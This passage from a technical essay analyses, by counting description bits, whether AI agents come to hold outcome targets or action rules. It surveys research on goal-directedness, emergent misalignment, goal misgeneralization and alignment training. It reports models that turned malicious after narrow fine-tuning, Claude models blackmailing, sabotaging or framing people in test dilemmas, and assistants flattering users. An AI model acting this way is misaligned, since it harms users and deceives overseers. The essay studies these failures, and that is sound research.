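A rule that took 2 bits as a line in the table takes 8 bits as an exception, so adopting a target quadruples the description length of every leftover rule. *Value systematization* describes a similar effect in an agent that has absorbed all but one of its values into a broader one. The remaining value is likely to be disproportionately complex, and the agent can become much simpler by discarding it.

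Replacing the table with the target and its five exceptions saves 42 bits and changes no responses, so conservatism is no reason against it. Dropping the exceptions saves another 40 bits but changes five responses. To weigh simplicity against conservatism, suppose the assistant will accept up to c extra bits of description to keep one response unchanged, and that 30 of its 64 responses are full answers.

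| Description | Bits | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|
| Table of rules | 128 | 0 |
| Target with five exceptions | 86 | 0 |
| Target alone | 46 | 5 |
| "Answer every request in full" | 2 | 34 |

If c is above 8, the assistant keeps the exceptions. If c is between about 1.5 and 8, it drops them and keeps the target. Below 1.5, it drops the target as well, because the blanket rule saves 44 more bits and changes only 29 more responses. The assistant therefore ends up with a bare outcome target only when its conservatism is moderate. If its preference for simplicity is strong enough, it keeps only a single action rule, which is close to Ruthenis's remark that having no values at all would be simplest. Nobody has measured c for a real system, and it would probably be higher for some responses than others, depending partly on whether the system classed them as errors.

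### The world model isn't free

The count so far assumes the assistant already has the world model. Written out in full, the model gives one of 64 outcomes for each of 4 responses, which takes 24 bits per request, or 1,536 bits for all 64 requests. An assistant that built it only to pursue a target would use 24 bits per request to save 2, and the total excess would grow with the number of requests. Even a minimal model that recorded only which response leads to the target would take 2 bits per request, the same as the rule it replaced.

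A target therefore makes the whole agent simpler only if the agent needs a world model anyway, for example to predict what will happen, or if the model itself compresses well. A few facts about medicines might predict the results of a thousand answers about doses. *Value systematization* measures a value's simplicity relative to the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. But Ngo doubts how much simpler systematization would make an agent overall, since the agent may need more complicated strategies to pursue a simpler value. The bit count suggests that this doubt is serious for an agent that predicts little, but much less serious for one that already predicts a lot.

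An agent that adopts an outcome target also has a reason to keep its old rules, because looking up an answer is faster than working out what serves a goal. Ngo notes that utilitarians mostly rely on stored subgoals instead of calculating welfare each time. If an assistant adopted a 6-bit target but kept its existing table for everyday use, it would have 134 bits in total, 6 more than the table alone. The target would still matter to its behavior, because the assistant could use it to revise the table.

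### Turning a target back into a rule

Suppose the assistant settles on the 46-bit program. It could treat the program as a target, or as part of the action rule "respond as a seeker of this outcome would." The rule specifies how to act whatever results, and it gives the same 64 responses as the target. With a 5-bit wrapper, as in the earlier examples, the rule takes 51 bits. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that this conversion works for any goal if the prior ignores computing time. Describing a goal-seeker without attributing a goal to it adds at most the length of an interpreter, a program that works out what a seeker of a given goal would do. The interpreter is the same length for every goal.

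The length of a description therefore doesn't settle whether the agent holds the goal, but the agent's behavior might once its search improves. Suppose a developer adds a fifth response, looking up the answer in a medical database, and improves the assistant's search routine so that it can consider this option. An assistant that holds the target will start using the database whenever that would leave the user better informed, while one that only follows a fixed policy will carry on as before.

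The rule about responding "as a seeker would" doesn't specify which seeker. If it means the assistant's current routine, the rule produces every new action that the target produces, and calling it a rule makes no practical difference. If it means the old routine, the assistant has to store a copy of that routine alongside the new one, which takes 40 more bits. It is therefore simpler for an assistant that uses one improving routine for many purposes to act like an agent that holds the target. If nothing else uses the routine, the assistant doesn't need a second copy under either reading, so this advantage disappears.

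Rohin Shah makes a similar comparison in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two tic-tac-toe players. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a complete table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first player still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any halfway competent opponent. Shah treats the claim that an agent has a goal as a prediction about what it will do in new circumstances. He doesn't count "follow this particular policy" as a goal, though he admits he has no theory of what counts as one.

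Most agents probably fall between the two players. A commenter on *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a spectrum from algorithms that memorize plans to algorithms that work out every action on the spot. The assistant might look up its responses to 50 familiar requests and work out its responses to the other 14. Researchers could estimate how much the target controls its behavior by changing its predictions about the results of its responses and counting how many of the 64 responses change.

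### Any behavior maximizes some utility

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This might seem to show that capable agents must have goals, and some writers on AI risk have taken it as a reason to expect advanced systems to pursue outcomes.

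Shah objects that the theorem doesn't say what the utility function is about. For any policy, let h be the whole history of what the agent has observed and done, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

This is the greedy pair's reward applied to whole histories instead of single situations, and the policy maximizes it for the same reason. If departing from the policy could let the agent continue for longer, the agent could give up a reward of 1 now and get more later. Setting all reward after the first departure to zero removes that incentive. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's point with a creature that only twitches, which also maximizes some utility function.

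Circular preferences are the standard example of inconsistent preferences. A woman who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with, three cents poorer. But if she cares about whole histories, she may value having made those trades. A commenter replied to Shah that training would eliminate such preferences, because a system that lost resources through circular trades would score badly on later outcomes. Another answered that this adds the premise that training makes outcomes matter to the system. That answer seems right, and Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

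Simplicity could be the missing premise. Shah suggests that a utility function that a system represents explicitly has to be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions usually lead to goal-directed behavior. The bit counts for the assistant partly support this. With an existing routine, a utility function that rewards an informed user takes 6 bits, while one that rewards the exact contents of the table takes at least 46, if the target and its five exceptions are the shortest description of the table. But a utility function that rewards twitching, or answering every request in full, is as short as any that rewards an outcome. Simplicity favors outcomes only when an agent's actions vary a lot from case to case but have a common result.

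### Formal tests of goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between goals and rules into a calculation. Their observer compares two kinds of description. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" has a utility function and usually takes the action that best serves it, with some rate of error. If the observer starts with even odds, then

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

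where M_g is the probability of the behavior averaged over all the agent descriptions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

"Agents and Devices" tests this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. A device description gives the triangle's next move for each of the 24 combinations of its last move and what is in front of it. In an agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons.

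| Behavior of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | More than 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon it reaches is much harder to reach by accident. The result also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, it looked more like a device than an agent unless the observer allowed for agents that change their goals.

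Two of Orseau and colleagues' informal examples show that we can learn little about what is inside a system from a short description of its goal. A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating when the room is too cold, or as an agent that keeps the room near a set temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network by its weights takes a very long description, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Yet if someone reversed the rules of Go, the network on its own would presumably keep playing to win under the old rules, as the tic-tac-toe table would.

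The interpreter is also a problem for the test, because it lets a device description imitate any agent with a fixed increase in length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time to weaken this effect. But their agent descriptions aren't penalized for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose offsetting that by, for example, counting the length of the utility function twice. This may work in practice, but the boundary between agents and devices then depends on how large a penalty the observer chooses.

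MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with k possible actions, the score is

max E[log q(a|s) − log(1/k)]

Here q is the prediction for an agent that pursues the goal with a given amount of noise, and the maximum is over all amounts of noise. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80 percent chance of going toward the cheese, so the score, using natural logarithms, is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

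A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The measure shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behavior, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but it assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption about the planner.

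The measure would be useless if it allowed goals about the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward a chosen set of variables, which can exclude the actions. Suppose the assistant's 64 requests are equally common and exactly one response to each leaves the user well informed. The assistant then scores 1.48 out of a possible 2 bits toward leaving the user well informed, but the full 2 bits toward its own responses. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces.

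They also prove that if an agent can influence its end only through a particular means, it can look at least as goal-directed toward the means as toward the end. So an assistant that informed users only to earn good ratings would score at least as high for informing them as for earning the ratings, provided its responses affected the ratings only by informing users.

A further experiment used a simulated grid where an agent tried to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew, an optimal agent's score for trying to reach it fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so appeared to be trying to reach only those.

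The score covers only the situations that an agent's current behavior leads it to. The two tic-tac-toe players would therefore get the same score as each other before the rules changed. An assistant that held its target would also score the same as one that followed a frozen copy of the old routine. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions on the environment might distinguish real goals from ones that only fit past behavior, but they leave this to future work. They also hope to test for goals defined over a network's internal states.

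### Whether compressed concepts make simpler goals

Ngo has set out a more ambitious argument from compression, which he presented as a reconstruction of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking and didn't endorse. In this argument, more intelligent agents compress their representations more, including their goals. The simplest goals tend to add up many small, independent parts across a wide region. If compression continues far enough, a very intelligent agent might therefore end up with a goal like filling the universe with copies of a tiny molecular pattern.

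One commenter answered that a better set of concepts can shorten the description of a goal without changing the goal. For example, a simple AI might have to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When it learns the concept "even", it can describe its goal in fewer bits, but it still picks the same numbers.

This is right about the ten numbers, and it matches the first step of the assistant's compression, from 128 bits to 86 with no change in behavior. But the two descriptions give different answers once the AI has to choose from a longer list, because "even" includes 12 and the old list of five numbers doesn't. Lossless compression can therefore still affect what an agent does in cases it hasn't met.

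Ngo replied that some goals have no simple counterpart in the new concepts. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth, and then learns that the earth is round, could keep the goal only by keeping a model of a whole imaginary world in which the earth is flat. It would be simpler to adopt a related goal, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles, and different people could reasonably choose different replacements. This is a good argument about confused goals, but the assistant's rule about doses isn't confused, and the assistant wouldn't have to give it up after learning more pharmacology.

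Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent creatures also represent more things. A dog is smarter than a paramecium and seems to have more complicated goals, and people's goals are more complicated still. The full description of a creature's goals may therefore get longer even as each concept in it gets shorter. A third commenter objected that Ngo was using "compressed" in two senses. A network compresses a picture when it turns thousands of pixels into the label "dog", but the function that does this can be very complicated. A simple label for an outcome therefore doesn't guarantee a simple way to recognize it, and the 6-bit name in the assistant's example is short only because the world model already contains whatever it refers to.

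In a follow-up, Ngo accepted that intelligent agents keep many details for quick use, as a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers particular animals. He revised his claim to say that intelligence makes representations more systematic, rather than more compressed, with simple principles at the top of a hierarchy and details below. He expects this to apply to goals partly because an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into cases that its old categories don't cover. The revised claim is more believable, but Ngo says he can't justify it rigorously. Counting bits also no longer supports it, since the agent may store more in total than before.

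### A character can be the shorter summary

An agent could also summarize its rules as a character. A language model has learned to write like many kinds of people, so it may be able to specify a character in as few bits as an outcome. Suppose the assistant can choose from 64 characters, and one of them, a careful pharmacist, would give 62 of the assistant's 64 responses. The pharmacist would decline to explain how to get into a neighbor's email, so that response no longer needs an exception. Naming the pharmacist takes 6 bits and the two remaining exceptions take 16, for a total of 22. The outcome target and its five exceptions take 46 bits with an existing routine. The prior would therefore favor the character by about 17 million to one, and the assistant would have no single outcome to pursue.

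Experiments show that training a language model on a narrow task can produce a broad disposition. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding and reports the same effect from other training methods, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families, in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and after very small changes to the weights.

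These models can learn the narrow lesson, but training doesn't usually produce it. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes training models to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere, which required adding a penalty for changing their behavior in other areas. A later paper with the title reversed, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that the general solution was measurably more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

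A commenter on the earlier update suggested that this is because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to learn a connection between the kind of question and the kind of answer, while a change of personality applies to everything. Exceptions lengthen the assistant's description for the same reason, since 6 of the 8 bits specify which request the exception is for. The commenter added that the distinction isn't sharp, since some personalities involve behaving differently in different situations.

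Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect weakens with distance from the training data, whereas a model that simply adopted a bad character might be expected to behave badly everywhere. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from that of the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers were after training. Before training, the correlation was close to zero. These figures use the layer of each network that predicted best, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

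Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code. This roughly halved the misalignment on average. When they instead instructed a model to be evil, its answers showed no such relationship with distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. Their results are evidence against a complete switch of character, but a model could still learn a disposition that applies to similar questions, which would be broader than the rules it was trained on.

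The concept of a character still seems to explain part of the spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies how far behavior fine-tuned under one set of instructions carries over to others. The behavior spread further when the model's internal representation of the character it played under the training instructions was closer to that of its default character. When the researchers used unrelated web text to bring the two representations closer, behavior learned in later training spread further.

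Superficial features of the data can also change the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a behavior's frequency in the area of training often predicts its frequency elsewhere. For an unsafe persona, the behavior spread more strongly when training changed only early layers of the network than when it changed only later ones. How far the same behavior spreads can therefore depend on which weights training changes, and a count of bits doesn't capture this. The experiments mainly measure what models write, so they don't show whether a model that has become broadly malicious is trying to bring about any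 particular outcome.

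## Which outcome target is chosen and how it acts in new situations

If the assistant replaces its rules with an outcome target, several of its 64 named outcomes may fit the old rules equally well. Those outcomes can still call for different responses to new kinds of request.

### Two targets of the same length

Suppose the assistant's world model can now give each response several outcomes instead of one, so that one answer can leave a user both well informed and pleased. Suppose also that for each of the 64 familiar requests, the response that leads to "The user is well informed" is the one that leads to "The user is pleased". The routine then gives the same 64 responses with either target, matching 59 of the old rules and missing the same five.

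Then 16 new kinds of request arrive, and the two targets call for different responses to each. In one, a man asks what is good about a diet he has just started, which is dangerous with his heart medicine. Fully answering his question without a warning pleases him, while including the warning informs him but doesn't please him.

Each target takes 86 bits with its routine and five exceptions, so the simplicity prior gives the two even odds. Conservatism doesn't break the tie, because dropping the exceptions would change the same five responses under either target. The choice will depend on something else, such as which target the assistant happened to consider first, and that choice will determine what the assistant tells the man about his diet.

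Evidence from the same environment can distinguish these two targets, which isn't true of reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. One example of the right response to any of the 16 requests would be enough, but a developer can only include one if they have thought of those requests. If they drew training examples at random from all 80 kinds of request, 10 examples would include at least one of the 16 about 89 percent of the time, and 20 examples would do so about 99 percent of the time.

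### What makes a name short

Giving every outcome a 6-bit name treats all 64 as equally useful. A more efficient code gives shorter names to concepts that are used more often, and a concept that accounts for a fraction f of all uses gets a name of about log₂(1/f) bits. Suppose the assistant learned its world model by predicting conversations. Whether people are pleased affects nearly everything they type next, so the concept of being pleased might account for one use in 8 and take 3 bits. The concept of being well informed might account for one use in 512 and take 9 bits. The prior would then favor pleasing users by 64 to 1, although both targets fit the old rules equally well.

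A target is even harder to describe if the world model has no concept for it. Ngo points out in *Value systematization* that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. An assistant with no concept of being well informed would have to build one from other concepts, and naming just three of them at 6 bits each would take 18 bits.

Ngo uses this dependence on concepts to question whether a very intelligent agent would end up wanting copies of a tiny molecular pattern. He argues that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, as people do, so "maximizing power" could be a fairly simple value for it and much closer to what it valued before. He adds that "maximizing human flourishing" might be almost as good a candidate.

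Even a 10-bit gap, though, would make flourishing 1,024 times less probable than power under a simplicity prior. Flourishing could make up for this by fitting the agent's earlier values with fewer exceptions. In the assistant's example, two fewer exceptions would save 16 bits. Ngo's suggestion is therefore encouraging only if training has already given the agent values that fit flourishing better than they fit power.

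Some short targets have no clear meaning in new situations. "Getting high reward" is a simple value for a system in training, but Ngo notes that it is underdefined once training stops. He expects systems to move toward values that are well defined in more circumstances. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, countered that a system could care about reward only if the current episode ends up in its training data. Ngo thinks this condition is too messy to last, partly because the system's own actions might affect whether the episode is included. If Ngo is right, an agent has a reason to reject some targets whatever their length. The assistant's two targets would still be tied, because both are well defined for all 80 requests.

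### A known target and two world models

An observer who knows an agent's target may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this under assumptions that favor the observer. The AI system always takes the action with the highest expected utility under its world model, and the observer can see the utility the system maximizes. The system is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the training environment. The observer can also see those effects, but cannot see the world model.

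In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects whether a patient gets better. Patients are of five equally common kinds, which differ in ways nobody records. Treatment 1 helps three of the five and treatment 0 helps two, so the AI prefers treatment 1 on average. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models the AI might have.

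| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Treatments that help at usual pressure | Treatments that help at pressure 1, first model | Treatments that help at pressure 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | neither | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | both | both | both |
| E | 0 | neither | 1 | 0 |

Both models predict the same observations in the training environment. They also make the same predictions for patients A and D at pressure 1, because that is those patients' usual pressure. Their predictions differ for the other three patients, whom nobody has seen at that pressure. Once the second drug fixes everyone's pressure at 1, treatment 1 helps 4/5 of patients under the first model and treatment 0 helps 1/5. Under the second model, treatment 0 helps 4/5 and treatment 1 helps 2/5. The AI will therefore keep its usual preference if it has the first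 model and reverse it if it has the second.

The hospital could give the second drug to a few patients and find out what happens. But that would reveal what the AI believes only if the AI had learned from the same patients.

### When an observer can rule out an action

Theorem 1 in Bellot and colleagues covers new situations in which something fixes a variable at a known value. An observer can rule out an action exactly when some alternative would still do better even if, wherever the training data leave the result open, the observer assumes the worst for the alternative and the best for the original action.

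In the medical example, 40 percent of patients have pressure 1 in training, and treatment 1 helps all of them. Treatment 0 helps half of them, or 20 percent of all patients. If only treatment 0 worked for the 60 percent with pressure 0, it would help 80 percent of patients overall, and treatment 1 would help 40 percent. If only treatment 1 worked for that group, it would help everyone, and treatment 0 would help 20 percent. Treatment 1 could therefore be worse by 40 percentage points, and treatment 0 could be worse by 80, so the observer can't rule out either.

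The result changes if pressure 1 is common in training. Suppose 80 percent of patients have it and, as before, treatment 1 helps all of them while treatment 0 helps half. Treatment 1 then helps at least 80 percent of all patients. Treatment 0 helps at most 60 percent, which is half of the 80 percent plus all of the other 20 percent. The AI won't choose treatment 0, whatever world model it has learned.

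For this simple case, let q be the share of training patients who have the fixed value, and let δ be the difference in success rates among them. The observer can rule out the worse treatment when

qδ − (1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/(1 + δ)

Since δ is at most 1, the "new" condition must have been present in more than half of the training cases. This is a severe limit, because the situations people most want to predict usually came up rarely or never in training. Data from several environments can help, and Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI grounded in more environments is more predictable.

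If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different, and the observer doesn't know what, no amount of data from the original environment lets the observer rule out any action (Theorem 3). Partial information helps somewhat. For example, if the observer knows that 90 percent of patients in the new population have pressure 1, the maximum amount by which treatment 1 could be worse falls from 1 to 0.55.

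These bounds allow every world model that fits, however contrived. Someone could predict more by assuming a simple world model, but justifying that assumption would require evidence about which models the AI's training tends to produce.

If the AI pursues a different utility from the one the observer sees, and the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the AI's behavior gives no information about its choices in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI with its own measure of health. When the observed marker shows that a patient is healthy, the AI's measure agrees at least 90 percent of the time. Treatment 1 could then be worse by 0.64, since 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

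That assumption alone can never rule out an action, because 0.9 times a probability is always less than 1. The observer also needs to assume a limit on how often the AI's measure counts a sick patient as healthy. If that happens at most 10 percent of the time, then in the version where 80 percent of patients have pressure 1, treatment 1 scores at least 0.72 and treatment 0 at most 0.44 + 0.2 = 0.64, so the observer can again rule out treatment 0. A roughly known utility can therefore be enough, provided the observer has grounds for assuming limits on both kinds of disagreement.

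### Games in which the agent pursued something else

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experiments showing that trained agents can competently pursue something other than what their developers rewarded. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills outside its training environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

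In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end.

"Get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" all describe what the agent did in training. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not the coin was there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

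"Keep moving right" is an action rule, so CoinRun is poor evidence that the agent adopted an outcome target. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning, says its definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally. A system meets the definition if it is capable of what its developers intended but its behavior fits some other goal. Langosco and colleagues likewise say their work doesn't show that agents learn an internal optimization process.

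A maze experiment comes closer to showing an outcome target. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner, even though each new maze required a different route. We would expect an agent with an outcome target to reach the same place by many routes, although a habit of heading up and to the right might explain some of this behavior.

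In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The choice closely resembles the assistant's tie, since "the yellow thing" and "the line" fit the training equally well and are about equally short in English. The preference for color presumably came from how the network learns from images, which an English description doesn't capture.

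A substitute goal can also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its length. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

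More varied training helped, but the size of the improvement depended on the kind of variation. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In the maze, where the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. This is probably because cheese near the corner does little to distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", while a coin in the middle of a level clearly distinguishes "go to the coin" from "go to the end".

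*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, proposes learning several reward functions that fit the same training data. An assistant that did this could keep both of its targets, notice that they conflict over the man's diet, and ask its developer which one to follow. It would still have to think of both targets first.

Improving the agent's world model doesn't solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better predictions can make matters worse when the target is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently toward it. For example, an assistant that aims to please users will become more skilled at telling them what they want to hear.

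### Training on cases and training on reasons

Language models already have many concepts before they are trained on good behavior, and those concepts can affect what they learn from it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could show different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Much as in the assistant's tie, the examples fit different values equally well, and the earlier documents determined which values the model learned.

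The reasons that accompany an example can also narrow down what a model learns from it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's language model, Claude, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22 percent of tests. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

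| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

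The examples in the second row all show the model refusing a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet they made little difference. Such examples fit many dispositions, from "be honest" to "refuse when the story looks like this one". An explanation fits fewer dispositions. If the model says it refuses because it opposes deception, that reason also applies to other kinds of stories.

The advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, look least like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much data modeled on the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus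 4.5.

The quality of the explanations mattered too. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate rose to 19 percent. The researchers don't fully understand why their methods work and can't rule out misconduct in situations their tests don't cover.

These results are good evidence that training on reasons changes behavior in a wider range of situations, but not that it gives a model an outcome target. The "reasons" are explanations written for the reader, and a model could learn to act and argue like someone with good principles without aiming at any particular outcome. Some findings suggest that the model had learned a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about the constitution,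 models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. Someone who simply wanted users to be well informed would have no reason to behave differently under another name.

Other recent work differs on how far alignment training generalizes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced those failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

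Both findings can be right, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, while a character has to work in situations that no benchmark covers. Neither finding shows which target a model has learned, since a model can stop flattering users because it wants them to know the truth or because it has learned a broad rule against flattery.

Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasons a poorer guide to what they are pursuing. His team at Anthropic is working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly. Written reasons would be little help in telling the assistant's two possible targets apart anyway. If asked why it answered a familiar request as it did, an assistant aiming to keep users well informed would give that as its reason, and one aiming to please them might well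 give the same reason because users like to hear it.
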